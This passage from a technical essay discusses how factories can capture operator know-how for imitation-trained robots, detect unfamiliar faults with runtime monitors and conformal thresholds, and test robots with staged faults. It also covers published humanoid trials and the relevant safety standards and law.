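The third way is to use the interviews to plan demonstrations. Ge and colleagues' robots learned to recover from failed starts this way, after copying routine successes had taught them nothing about recovery. The table shows that some runs should use a worn track and others bent parts, without the demonstrator knowing which to expect. The recording also needs a touch sensor, because the deciding cue was an edge under the operator's fingertip. The same incidents can later serve as test cases.

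These methods work best together because a stop rule can protect the machine from the first day, while the factory collects demonstrations of what to do after a stop.

### Disagreement, invented reasons and reluctance

Brown and colleagues note that experts given the same information don't all make the same decision, and that interviewers using these methods aren't there to judge who was right. A factory can't stay neutral, because its robot has to act. But disagreement can be useful. XCON's experts sometimes disagreed about the best configuration, and resolving those disagreements improved the computers the company delivered. If two operators still disagree after comparing their reasons, the case is probably a judgment call, and the robot should ask a person.

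Klein and MacGregor warn that experts may be unwilling to contradict one another for professional reasons, so it makes sense to interview them separately. Choosing whom to interview is also difficult, because the most skilled people are often the busiest, some dislike talking about their work, and seniority is an imperfect guide to ability.

More worryingly, operators may sincerely give reasons they didn't have at the time, as some of the students at the simulated crane may have done. Questions about options may encourage this. Klein and MacGregor found that fire commanders usually considered one option at a time and took the first that seemed workable. One commander planning to rescue an unconscious woman from an overpass thought of a harness, rejected it, rejected a second device, and then settled on a ladder belt without comparing the three. If you ask an operator why she didn't run the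 feeder more slowly, she may give a sensible reason for rejecting the idea even if it never occurred to her.

An invented reason can still be good advice, since slowing down might well be a mistake. It does harm when it leads the robot to rely on the wrong cue. If an operator says she heard the drive grinding but actually noticed a vibration in the floor, a microphone won't help the robot detect the fault. The factory can check which cue she uses by staging the fault with one cue removed at a time and seeing whether she still detects it.

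Finally, operators may not want to help. The Campbell project reportedly set out to replace a man who was already retiring, but a worker twenty years from retirement has more to lose. Her knowledge of odd faults may be the main reason her employer can't easily replace her. Managers near Delhi recorded tailors without telling them why, and those tailors would have little reason to explain their hardest decisions afterwards. An employer can make workers wear cameras more easily than it can make them speak candidly. Workers might be more willing if the employer paid them for the interviews or guaranteed them a role supervising the robots, provided they believed the promise.

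### When nobody practises any more

Even willing experts are in limited supply, because automation can stop new ones from developing. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating the routine part of a job leaves the operator with the difficult part while taking away the practice that made her good at it. Manual skills and the ability to recall knowledge about a process both fade without use, and people develop that knowledge by acting and seeing what happens. Yet the person who takes over when the automatic system fails needs more skill than usual, because conditions are abnormal. Bainbridge pointed out that early automated plants relied on people who had once run them by hand, and later generations would not have this experience.

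At our press, a robot might load every blank while one operator watches ten machines. Like the remote helpers who supervise a fleet, she would have the advantage of seeing known faults more often than before. But she would no longer handle thousands of good blanks, which is how a person learns what a normal one feels like. Her replacement might never have handled any, and would have less to tell an interviewer about a blank that felt slightly wrong.

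Bainbridge suggested letting operators take manual control briefly each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. A factory that stages faults to train its robots could use the same worn tracks and damaged drives to train apprentices. It would then have people who could correct the robot's rules when the machines change. Campbell may have lacked such people if it replaced Cimino with a program and trained no successor.

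## Recognising an unfamiliar fault and calling for help

Interviews and staged failures help mainly with faults that somebody already knows about. For other faults, the most practical reply to the sceptic is that a robot doesn't need to solve the problem if it can detect that something is wrong, stop and call a person. In principle, this requires no examples of the fault, only a good record of normal work, which routine recordings provide.

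### What a monitor measures

A monitor is a program that raises an alarm when a running policy seems likely to fail. It scores each moment of the run and compares the score with a threshold.

One common score measures how unlike the training data an observation is. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, computed it with two neural networks. One, g, has random settings that never change. The other, f, learns to match g's output on observations from successful runs. The score for an observation o is the distance between their outputs:

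$$s(o) = \lVert f(o) - g(o) \rVert.$$

The score is low for an ordinary view of the press because f was trained to predict g's output on similar views. It is usually high when a blank is standing on its edge, since f's training included no views like that.

A monitor can also check whether the policy's successive plans are consistent. A policy might plan sixteen movements, carry out eight and then plan again, so that consecutive plans overlap by eight movements. Agia's monitor samples many plans at each planning step, measures how far the two sets differ where they overlap, and adds up these differences over the run to get a score. A robot that keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right gets a high score.

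Other monitors estimate the chance of success directly. *SAFE* (2025) does this with a small network that uses the internal activations of a VLA. On simulated tasks left out of its training, the network rated failed runs as more likely to fail than successful ones about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) also predicts a compressed version of what the camera would see after a proposed action, so it can raise the alarm before the robot moves. Both monitors learned from failed runs as well as successful ones, so they may be less suited to a fault that nobody has recorded.

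### Setting the alarm threshold

Conformal calibration is a way of choosing a threshold that limits false alarms. Engineers record n successful runs that the monitor didn't train on and note the highest score in each. If they will accept false alarms in a share α of successful runs, they set the threshold at the k-th smallest of those scores, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and an allowance of 5%, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the monitor raises an alarm when a run scores above the 95th smallest.

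This works because the score of a hundredth successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to take any rank from 1 (lowest) to 100 among all the scores. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 96th or higher, which has a probability of 5 in 100.

At a station that runs 500 cycles in an eight-hour shift, a 5 per cent false-call rate means about 25 false calls a shift. Someone looking after ten such stations would get 250, or about one every two minutes. A fault that occurs once in 2,000 hours would turn up once in 250 shifts, and in that time one station would produce about 6,250 false calls.

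A factory could insist on one false call per shift, a false-call rate of 0.2%. Calibrating for that rate takes at least 499 successful runs, which the station produces in a day. But raising the threshold means missing more faults, and someone has to confirm that the calibration runs were normal, because if the pins were already worn in those runs, worn pins would count as normal.

The limit on false alarms applies only to runs like those in the calibration set, so new lighting or a different batch of steel can invalidate it. It also does not measure the share of new faults that the monitor will catch. A monitor that drew random numbers could meet the 5% limit and would catch about 5% of faults. Agia notes that a guarantee about catching failures would require failed runs to calibrate on.

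### Early results without failure data

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (March 2025), Xu, Nguyen and colleagues compared nine scores for detecting failures, none of which needed examples of failure. They paired most of the scores with a conformal threshold that varied during a run, with a 5% allowance for false alarms. In the hardware tests, a two-armed robot either folded a towel or set a fallen cup upright and wiped up the spill.

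They reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged as failures. Guessing gives 50%. The best scoring method in each setting averaged about 74% on the real robot. This somewhat overstates what a factory could expect, since it would have to choose a method before knowing which would do best.

The results in unfamiliar settings matter more for new faults. The researchers crumpled the towel and put a spatula beside it, or gave the robot a green towel when it had trained with white and grey ones. With thresholds calibrated in the familiar setting, several monitors flagged most runs, including successful ones. Recalibrating on successful runs from the new setting helped, but a factory facing a new fault has no such runs. Xu and colleagues point out that many of the successes were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm.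 Even so, an operator would soon tire of a monitor that raised so many alarms during successful runs.

### Stronger monitors on real robots

Other monitors combine several signals. Römer and colleagues' monitor raises an alarm only when the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's sampled plans also vary widely. Agia's monitor, first published in 2024, compares plans and also uses a vision-language model to judge from video whether the task is progressing. This catches a robot that confidently does the wrong thing. In simulated tests of such failures, comparing plans alone caught 44%, and adding the vision-language model raised this to 93%.

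*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a monitor that reads a policy's internal activations. The table compares results from real robots.

| Monitor | Task | Failures caught | False alarms in successful runs | When the alarm came |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agia | Pushing a chair | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | After 9.6 seconds on average |
| Römer and colleagues | Pushing a chair | 100% | 7% | 27% of the way to the time limit |
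| Römer and colleagues | Folding a rope | 100% | 30% | 33% of the way to the time limit |
| *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* | A stove task | 8 of 11 | 1 of 8 | A median of 2 seconds before the operator stopped the attempt |

The rope test is the closest of these to a plant fault, because the researchers twisted the rope so that it bent differently. But the samples are small, and false alarms in 7% to 30% of runs would be far too many for a busy line.

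In October 2026, Liu and colleagues reported an average balanced accuracy of about 80% on three real tasks. *RoboMonitor*, a 2026 paper by Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues at Siemens, describes a monitor that caught 15 of 18 failures in 40 trials of packing reels, with no false triggers. The robot then recovered from 13 of them using responses the engineers had prepared. The monitor had been trained on labelled examples of the same task, so this is good evidence that it can detect known failures and weaker evidence that it can detect new ones.

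A second test of the activation-reading monitor, with cups, shows how narrow its training can be. The monitor raised an alarm for all six failures on the second cup but missed all four on the first. Those four attempts ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned about.

Some of the scores may also reflect little more than elapsed time. In most of these experiments, a run ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed run continues to the time limit. In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the monitor's score with a clock that had no access to the robot's sensors. The clock matched or beat the balanced accuracy of Römer and colleagues' monitor on four of five tasks, including both real-world tasks.

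The monitor compares better with the clock when early alarms earn extra credit. Scored this way, the monitor got 0.68 on the rope task and the clock got 0.50, so the monitor was using more than elapsed time. On the chair task the scores were 0.836 and 0.833, which leaves little evidence that the cameras helped. Li and colleagues do not consider it established that the monitor gives useful early warning.

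A clock is still worth having, since it costs almost nothing and would catch a stalled feeder. It would miss worn pins, because the press still finishes its cycle on time but turns out a bad part.

### Faults that look normal to the cameras

A machine that runs normally but sounds wrong is beyond any monitor that has only cameras. If the fault doesn't change what the monitor receives, an alarm is exactly as likely with the fault as without it:

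$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{fault}) = P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{normal}) \le 0.05.$$

Adding another sensor can change this, although better training can't. Xu and colleagues suggest sound or touch. Novelty scores are especially promising here, because a monitor trained on the sound of thousands of normal cycles could detect a grinding drive without any recording of a damaged one, though it might also raise a false alarm when a forklift passes.

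How engineers combine the scores also matters. Römer and colleagues' monitor raises an alarm only when both warning signs appear. Averaged over five tasks, it caught 91% of failures and raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs. When either sign was enough, it caught every failure but raised false alarms in 95% of successful runs. Requiring both signs is sensible for the robot's own mistakes, but it could be a serious error for plant faults, because a policy without a microphone would keep producing consistent plans while the drive failed. An odd sound alone may have to trigger the alarm.

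Gradual wear is hard to detect even with good sensors. A factory that recalibrates every month on recent runs will accept slightly more wear each time. It could avoid this by comparing current runs with recordings kept from when the pins were new.

### When stopping is not safe

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) defines lead time as the time between an alarm and the failure, and stresses that it must be long enough for corrective action. Two seconds could be enough to stop a press before its next stroke but not for a person to walk over, so the machine has to be able to wait until someone arrives.

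Our press can wait, as long as the robot's arm is clear of the tool. Other processes can't. Food left in a cannery's cooker goes on cooking, and plastic left in the hot barrel of a moulding machine breaks down. Suppose that a stop costs c whether or not there is a fault, and that running on through a fault costs L. If the probability of a fault is p, stopping is cheaper when

$$pL > c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > c/L.$$

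If a stop at the press costs 1 unit and a cracked tool costs 1,000, the robot should stop whenever the chance of a fault exceeds 0.1%. If stopping the cooker ruins a batch worth 400 and continuing through a fault costs 1,000, the robot should stop only when the chance of a fault exceeds 40%. Conformal calibration doesn't determine these thresholds, because it uses neither the costs nor the probability of a fault.

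Engineers can often prepare a better response than stopping everything. For example, the robot could stop loading cans while the cooker finishes those already inside. But engineers have to choose this response in advance, and an unfamiliar fault may make it unsafe. If the cooker's thermometer has failed, finishing the batch could leave food undercooked. An experienced operator might finish the batch anyway and set the cans aside for testing.

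### Who answers the call

The value of a call for help depends on how reliable the helper is. In Pathak and Krishna's model, a robot with almost no chance of diagnosing a fault would incur a penalty of about 11 if it acted alone, but only about 6 if it asked someone who is usually right.

Now suppose the call goes to someone who has never run the machine, and who answers correctly 40% of the time, unhelpfully 15% and wrongly 45%. The expected cost of asking, including 3 for the question itself, becomes

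$$3 + 0.4 \times 1 + 0.15 \times 11 + 0.45 \times 11 = 10.$$

The call for help has saved almost nothing. These percentages are invented, but they show how much the reply depends on keeping knowledgeable people available. As Bainbridge warned, automation can erode that knowledge. Wrong answers can also do lasting damage if the company trains the policy on the takeovers that follow.

False alarms make even good operators less useful. Someone who has pressed "resume" thousands of times without finding a fault will probably press it again when the drive is grinding. *Physical AI* adds that an alarm isn't false just because an intervention prevented the failure. A factory that logs every uneventful stop as a false alarm may therefore raise the alarm threshold for the wrong reason.

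A robot's call for help would be more useful if it included the last minute of video and sound, the machine's log and the number of similar stops that day. A remote helper would then have some of the information available to an operator beside the machine, though they couldn't feel a worn edge.

### What a monitor supplies

A monitor supplies only one of the five abilities needed to handle a rare failure. It can notice a fault, but only if the fault changes its sensor readings. It can trigger a safe state, but engineers have to design that state for each process. It usually can't diagnose the fault, because a bent part and a change in the lighting could produce the same high score. Corrections have to come from elsewhere, such as the prepared recoveries that Ajith and colleagues used.

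People still make most of the judgment calls. The threshold determines whether the robot continues or calls someone, but engineers set it before they know what the fault will be. Kim and colleagues consider interventions triggered by uncertainty one of the immature parts of robot safety.

If a press can safely wait for help and an experienced operator is nearby, a monitor that detects only half of the unfamiliar faults could still prevent a good deal of damage. The factory would need to stage faults to find out which ones the monitor detects.

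## Testing for missing competence before deployment

A factory that stages faults to check its monitor can use the same faults to test everything else the robot is supposed to do. The fifth premise of the sceptical argument is that ordinary tests do not reveal missing competence. A manager deciding whether to buy a robot will probably look first at the figures that robot companies publish, so they are a good place to start.

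### What the published figures cover

In March 2026, Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and electric cars, tested humanoid robots at loading self-tapping nuts in its car factory. Their success rate was 90.2% over three hours of continuous autonomous work (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). By July it was 98%, one percentage point below the rate for human workers, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026). The robots had also begun folding parts bins and sorting the soft plastic covers for the sides of a car's centre console, with a 90% success rate at each.

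On 3 November, Xiaomi announced that its robots had worked an eight-hour shift at the cover station and met the full day's production requirements (Gasgoo, *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress*, 2026). In July, the company's evidence of long continuous work had been only an uncut 15-minute video (辛, *小米机器人亮出4个月“实习成绩单”*, 2026). According to 易, two robots shared the work. When a cover slipped or caught in its slot, the robot pulled it back a little and tried again, and the safety operator standing by never had to step in.

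A conventional arm would have stopped with an error each time, so this is a real achievement. But slipped and badly inserted covers are mostly execution errors. Maxam (2026), in *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory*, also relays the news site Electrek's observation that Xiaomi did not say how many covers the robots sorted or what share they got right.

AGIBOT, another Chinese company, shipped more humanoid robots than any other company in the first half of 2026, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot's Convenience Store Test* (2026). In an April press release, AGIBOT (2026) reported that its robots had loaded tablet computers into test fixtures for over 140 hours, with a success rate above 99.9% and downtime below 4%. At the stated top speed of 310 tablets an hour, the robots would load about 43,000 tablets in 140 hours. A 99.9% success rate would allow about 43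 failures, and 4% downtime would allow 5.6 hours of stoppages. The release does not describe these failures and stoppages, which would probably include any rare faults.

On 2 and 3 November, six AGIBOT robots staffed a working convenience store in Shanghai for 24 hours. They completed 1,730 tasks, of which 683 were greeting customers, and AGIBOT judged that four of the six had passed their probation. The robot that restocked the shelves was too passive and could not keep up. The cleaning robot cleared 128 tables but also wandered out of the shop. TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026) explains that the robot left its route after coming across a full rubbish bin during the night shift. A full bin is roughly like a plant fault, and an ordinary one that any shop worker could handle, but the count of cleared tables does not reveal that the robot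 failed to handle it.

The robots' pass marks depended on time on duty, the number of services completed, performance across four shifts and customer ratings, according to 新智元's *全网200万人爆笑围观，6个机器人熬夜极限pk，4台卷王成功上岸* (2026). Visitors also tried to make the robots fail. One moved packets of chewing gum to the wrong place on a shelf, and the restocking robot detected the change and put them back. These pranks were in effect staged faults, but neither 新智元 nor TechSpot gives a score for them. An AGIBOT vice-president told Gasgoo that the company tracked how often people took over and how long the robots took to recover from anomalies. Those two figures would be more useful to a factory than the total of 1,730 tasks.

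### What a clean run can show

Suppose a robot fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the others. The chance that it completes n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would make this chance less than 5%. The largest value that remains possible is given by

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

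because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also works for time: after H hours without an event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/H per hour.

Xiaomi's two robots worked for at most 16 robot-hours, since they also had to charge. With no interventions, the upper limit is 3/16, or about 0.19 interventions per robot-hour. The result is therefore compatible with a robot that needs help about every five hours. The true rate may be much lower, but one shift is too little data to establish that. This calculation also assumes that nobody chose the shift for publication because it went well.

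The July figure has a similar problem. humanoid.guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* notes that Xiaomi did not give the number of parts handled. If the robots got 98 out of 100 right, the true rate could be from about 93% to 99%. If they got 9,800 out of 10,000 right, the uncertainty would be about 0.3 percentage points either way.

A press fault that occurs once in 2,000 hours has less than a 1% chance of appearing in 16 robot-hours. To show with 95% confidence that a robot needs help less than once in 2,000 hours, a factory would have to watch it for 6,000 robot-hours without an intervention. That would take two robots 375 eight-hour shifts.

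### How averages hide the gap

Suppose two robots load the same kind of press and both succeed in 99% of routine cycles. A plant fault occurs in 0.5% of cycles. The first robot handles none of these faults and the second handles all of them. Their overall success rates are

$$0.995 \times 0.99 + 0.005 \times 0 = 98.5\%,$$
$$0.995 \times 0.99 + 0.005 \times 1 = 99.0\%.$$

A buyer comparing these numbers would hardly notice the difference, and in a short trial the worse robot could easily come out ahead. If a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of cycles needed for each robot is about

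$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\; \frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 7{,}700,$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%. The difference between the rates is squared, so rarer faults are much harder to see. If faults occur in 0.05% of cycles instead of 0.5%, each robot needs about 640,000 cycles.

The same could be true of Xiaomi's robots, which were one percentage point behind the workers in July. That gap might come entirely from faults that the workers handled and the robots did not, or it might have nothing to do with faults.

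In the example, 7,700 cycles would contain about 39 faults. The tester learns about fault handling only from those 39, and the other cycles mostly add noise. Staging 20 faults for each robot and counting how many it handles is much quicker. The first robot will fail all 20 and the second will handle all 20. The tester can then say, with 95% confidence in each case, that the first robot handles fewer than 14% of such faults and the second more than 86%. If the robots' success rates are closer, the tester needs more trials. Distinguishing a robot that handles half of the faults from one that handles 80% would take about 36 trials for each.

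The fifth premise is therefore right about ordinary success rates, but a modest number of deliberate tests can reveal a large gap.

### Choosing the faults

The results will depend heavily on which faults the factory chooses, and it can draw them from at least three sources. Its stoppage log shows what has gone wrong and how often, though it may omit short stops that operators clear without reporting them. Hazard analysis, in which engineers go through the machine part by part and ask how each could fail and what would follow, can add faults that have not happened yet. Interviews with operators can add faults missing from both the log and the analysis, and reveal which faults look alike.

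The factory can then group the faults into families, putting together those that have the same cause and call for much the same response. All degrees of wear in the feeder's track would form one family, and parts bent in various ways would form another. A robot may do well on one family and badly on another that looks nearly identical, so each needs its own score.

The list should also include harmless oddities, such as a blank that is shiny but dry or a forklift passing noisily behind the press. Otherwise, a robot that stops and calls someone whenever anything changes will get a perfect score. For example, a tester could hide 20 faults and 20 oddities among several hundred normal cycles, then report how many faults the robot handled and how often it stopped unnecessarily.

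### Keeping whole families out of training

Developers usually test a policy on situations that were not in its training data, but these are often close variants of ones that were. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a system that controls a simulated household robot. After diagnosing its failures in 100 attempts at 20 tasks, they made several improvements and tested the system from new starting conditions, where it succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 18% for the original. This was a sensible check that they had not just tuned the system to particular attempts, but the tasks were the same, so the result doesn't show how well the system would do at different tasks.

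To find out how a robot handles unfamiliar faults, a factory has to keep at least one whole family of faults out of training. It could train the feeder robot on bent parts and dirty tracks, but never on worn tracks, and then test it on all three. The scores on bent parts and dirty tracks measure how well the training worked, and the score on worn tracks gives some idea of how the robot would handle a fault it wasn't trained on.

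Someone outside the development team should choose these families and keep them secret, because a developer who knows that worn tracks are in the test will find it hard not to prepare for them. The factory will also need several families in reserve. Once a test shows that the robot handles worn tracks badly, the developers should train it on them, and worn tracks can then no longer be used to test how it handles an unfamiliar fault.

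Keeping the staged fault secret is not enough if the policy started from a large pretrained model such as π0.7, which may have learned about worn tracks from someone else's data. One remedy is to search the training data for near-duplicates of the fault. Software can convert each video clip into a list of numbers, with similar clips getting similar lists, and a person can then watch the clips closest to the staged fault. A text search can cover captions and manuals.

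Agia has developed a more direct check, which uses influence functions to trace a policy's successes and failures back to the demonstrations that most influenced them. These functions estimate how the policy's performance would change if a given demonstration had more or less weight in training. Suppose the robot handles the worn track correctly. If the most influential demonstrations show someone dealing with a worn track in another factory, the family was not actually held out. If they only show people removing stuck parts, the robot may have generalised well, or its usual response may have happened to be right. Varying the fault would help to tell which.

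A factory that buys a VLA may not have access to its training data. It could ask the vendor to search the data, or it could stage a fault in a custom-built part of its own machine, since such a fault is unlikely to appear in anyone else's recordings.

### Scoring the five abilities separately

A robot that mishandles a worn track may have failed to detect the problem, or detected it and attributed it to the parts. These failures need different remedies, but a pass-or-fail result doesn't distinguish between them. The table shows how a tester could use the feeder to examine each of the five abilities.

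| Ability | What the tester does | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Fits a worn track and lets the robot work | The robot reports a problem within a set number of stops |
| Making safe | The same | The feeder is off, the arm is clear and nothing restarts |
| Diagnosing | Uses a worn track in some runs and bent parts in others | The robot's response changes with the cause |
| Correcting | Tells the robot what the cause is | The robot does the part of the repair that it is able to do |
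| Deciding | Varies how often the stop recurs and whether a fitter is available | The robot's choice is one that experienced operators would accept |

Telling the robot the cause lets evaluators test its later abilities even if it would have failed at an earlier step. Otherwise, if the robot didn't detect the worn track, the test wouldn't show whether it could have corrected the problem.

The tester also needs a rule for identifying the cause of a failure when several things go wrong in one run. Wang and colleagues attributed each failure to the earliest error that the robot never recovered from. If the robot failed to grasp an object and never picked it up, they counted the failed grasp as the cause, whatever happened afterwards. Language-model agents proposed the labels, and human reviewers checked them. In a sample of 30 failures, three reviewers all agreed on 26. Wang and colleagues attributed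 17 of the original system's 81 failures to planning, 21 to driving to the wrong spot or stopping in a bad position, and 43 to handling objects.

The researchers used this breakdown to add help at the policy's weak points, such as a memory of what the robot had already done and a check that it could reach the object. They left the underlying policy unchanged, and the success rate rose from 19% to 47%.

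Their work also shows why good scores on separate skills can be misleading. The same policy succeeded at 80% of individual tasks, but the system built on it completed only 19% of longer tasks, which had 2 to 15 parts. Some of this drop is expected, because seven independent steps that each succeed 80% of the time will all succeed only 21% of the time. Handling a fault also requires all five abilities to work, so a robot with an independent 80% chance of getting each one right would handle only about a third of faults from start to finish.

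### Testing operators on the same faults

A score of 9 out of 20 means little until someone knows how well people do. The factory could give the same faults to experienced operators and to novices. It could also show experienced operators only what the robot's sensors record. Suppose the results are as follows:

| Who faces the 20 faults | Faults handled |
|---|---|
| Experienced operators at the machine | 18 |
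| Experienced operators using only the robot's sensor data | 10 |
| Novices at the machine | 8 |
| The robot | 9 |

These invented results would suggest that the robot's main problem is its sensors. It does about as well as an expert with the same information, so the factory should probably try adding a microphone or a touch sensor before collecting more demonstrations. If the robot had handled only 3 faults, the data would have contained cues it wasn't using, and the next step would be more or better training. If the novices had handled 17, the faults would not require much experience, and the test would provide little evidence about whether the robot had acquired any.

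The comparison needs several people in each group, because 20 faults are too few to judge one person. It should also be as realistic as safety allows. Operators who know they are being tested will watch more closely than they would late on an ordinary shift, so the test will overstate how well people perform. Testers can reduce this bias by placing faults in normal production without announcing them. When experienced operators disagree about a case after comparing their reasons, the robot should get credit for any of their answers, or for asking.

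### How many trials each family needs

If a robot's true reliability on a family of faults is R, it will handle n of them in a row with probability Rⁿ. To claim a reliability of at least 95% with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough trials that 0.95ⁿ is below 0.05. This takes 59 straight successes, since 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.048 and 0.95⁵⁸ is 0.051. If the tester allows one failure, the test takes 93 trials. The tester should fix the number of trials in advance, because someone who starts counting again after each failure will eventually get a run of 59.

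Not every fault deserves 59 trials. Let r be the number of times a year that a family occurs, L the cost each time the robot mishandles it, and B the annual loss that the factory will tolerate from that family. The highest tolerable failure rate, q, and the number of straight successes needed to support it are then

$$q = \frac{B}{rL}, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)},$$

with n rounded up. The table applies this to a factory with ten presses that will accept a loss of 100 units a year from each family. The frequencies and costs are only illustrative.

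| Fault family | Times a year | Cost if mishandled | Highest tolerable failure rate | Straight successes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jammed part | 400 | 1 | 25% | 11 |
| Worn pins | 10 | 50 | 20% | 14 |
| Scrap under the tool | 2 | 1,000 | 5% | 59 |
| Cracked frame | 1 | 20,000 | 0.5% | 598 |

The jam is by far the most common fault but needs the fewest trials, because each mistake costs little. Cracking a press frame 598 times to test the policy is impractical, so the factory should not rely on the policy for that fault. A separate force sensor could stop the press instead, and engineers can test a sensor many times without damaging anything. The factory also should not rely on the policy for faults that could injure someone. Guards and interlocks should protect people even when the policy does the wrong thing.

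The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the faults that will occur. If a tester puts the same scrap of metal in the same place 59 times, the result shows only that the robot can handle that scrap in that place. A better test would use many different scraps in different positions, some of them hard to see, in roughly the proportions in which they occur.

### Continuous runs, failure searches and simulators

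Researchers have also developed tests that need less preparation than staging faults by hand. *Habilis-β* (2026), from the company Tommoro Robotics, argues that single attempts from a carefully prepared start hide what happens in long operation, as objects end up slightly out of place and small errors accumulate. In its continuous-run test, the robot repeats a task for an hour, and the tester resets the scene only when the robot exceeds a time limit or an operator aborts the run. The tester records each reset as an intervention.

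On a humanoid robot doing logistics work, the researchers' policy completed 124 tasks in an hour with a success rate of 82.7%, but someone had to intervene every 137 seconds on average, or about 26 times. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 completed 19 tasks and needed about 78 interventions. The researchers also found that policies trained on separate episodes could do well in single trials but deteriorate quickly when they had to repeat the task.

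A test like this exposes drift and execution errors well, and staged faults would be easy to add, but the scoring needs to change first. If a robot stops because the pins are worn, the test records an intervention. A robot that keeps forcing blanks onto those pins and producing bad parts may score better, depending on how the tester defines a completed task. For plant faults, the tester should count justified calls for help, needless calls and missed faults separately.

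Automated search can help a tester choose which versions of a fault to stage. A program could vary the wear in a simulated track and the bend in a simulated part, run the policy on each combination and mark where it starts to fail. The tester would then stage a few cases near that boundary on the real machine. Recova's language-model program already searches a digital twin for failures, but it does so to produce training data. Testing more conditions close to each failure should also help find others, because failures clustered strongly in the *Mulligan* experiments.

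Such a search deliberately looks for failures, so the robot's failure rate in it doesn't estimate how often the robot will fail in the factory. The search also covers only what the simulator can vary, so finding no failures doesn't rule out those the simulator can't reproduce. If the simulated drive makes no sound, for example, the search can't show whether the robot can hear a drive grinding.

Simulators can rank systems correctly while getting the size of the difference wrong. Wang and colleagues tested their improved household system on a real robot, and success rose from 5 out of 20 trials to 13 out of 20, in line with the improvement in simulation. Tommoro's policy also beat π0.5 in both settings, but its average time between interventions was 29% longer than π0.5's in simulation and almost three times as long on the real robot. The simulated and real tasks were different, which may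 explain much of this gap.

Neither study involved plant faults. Simulators have done worse with these, as *FactoryNet* found when training detectors on simulated faults. Before relying on simulated tests, a factory should therefore stage at least some of the same faults on the real machine, with several versions of the policy, and check whether the simulated and real scores agree.

### Supervised operation before release

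After the staged tests, the robot should work on the real line under supervision for a while. This exposes it to whatever faults arise in production, beyond those the factory chose to stage. TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* (2026) reports that Xiaomi started this way and framed its March trial as an "internship".

The rule of three can help decide how long a trial should last. If ten robots work a combined 1,000 hours without a serious mistake, the factory can be 95% confident that their rate of serious mistakes is below about three per 1,000 robot-hours. Working those hours would take under three weeks on single shifts. That is far too short to test how the robots handle faults that occur once in several years, so the trial can't replace the staged tests.

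Counting interventions can miss faults, because a supervisor may overlook the same ones as the robot. Someone should also inspect the pins, the track and a sample of finished parts at the end of each shift. If the pins are worn and nobody raised an alarm, the factory has found a fault that the intervention count missed.

The factory will need to repeat some of the tests after each update. Retraining a policy on new takeovers may improve its handling of jams but make it worse at stopping for a strange noise. A company that retrains every week can't stage hundreds of faults each time, but it could rerun a few from each family of faults and save the full test for larger changes.

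### What the standards and the law require

Neither ISO 10218, the main robot safety standard, nor European law requires tests of this kind, because both are mostly about protecting people. The first part of the standard's current edition, published in 2025, covers industrial robots, and the second covers robot applications and robot cells. Whoever puts a cell together has to assess the risks to people, including those who clear jams or do maintenance, reduce those risks with measures such as guards and safe stops, and check that the measures work. A robot that keeps loading blanks onto worn pins could comply fully if nobody is in danger.

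The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers must assess and reduce a machine's risks before selling it, and design its controls so that hardware or software faults do not create hazardous situations. A machine whose behaviour evolves through machine learning must also not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and its risk assessment must account for foreseeable changes in its behaviour. If the learning system performs a safety function, such as detecting a person near the press, an independent body must take part in the assessment.

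A cloned policy would probably not need that independent assessment if it only loads parts and conventional guards and sensors protect people. The law therefore leaves scrap, broken tools and lost production largely to the buyer and the seller. A buyer could write the staged tests into the purchase contract, with a minimum score for each family. The compulsory risk assessment can also contribute to the fault list, since it already describes many ways the machine can go wrong.

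### Faults that nobody listed

Good performance on the listed faults can't show how a robot will handle an unlisted one. Holding out whole families of faults from training gives some evidence, but people thought of those families too, so those faults may be more common than the ones nobody thought of, or more similar to the training data. The unseen share estimates how often unlisted faults will occur, but not how the robot will respond to them.

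Testing faults one at a time also leaves out most combinations of faults, and an afternoon's test can't reproduce wear that develops over months while operators and robots adjust to it. A factory can install a worn part for the test, but the robot then faces a sudden change, which may be easier to notice than a gradual one.

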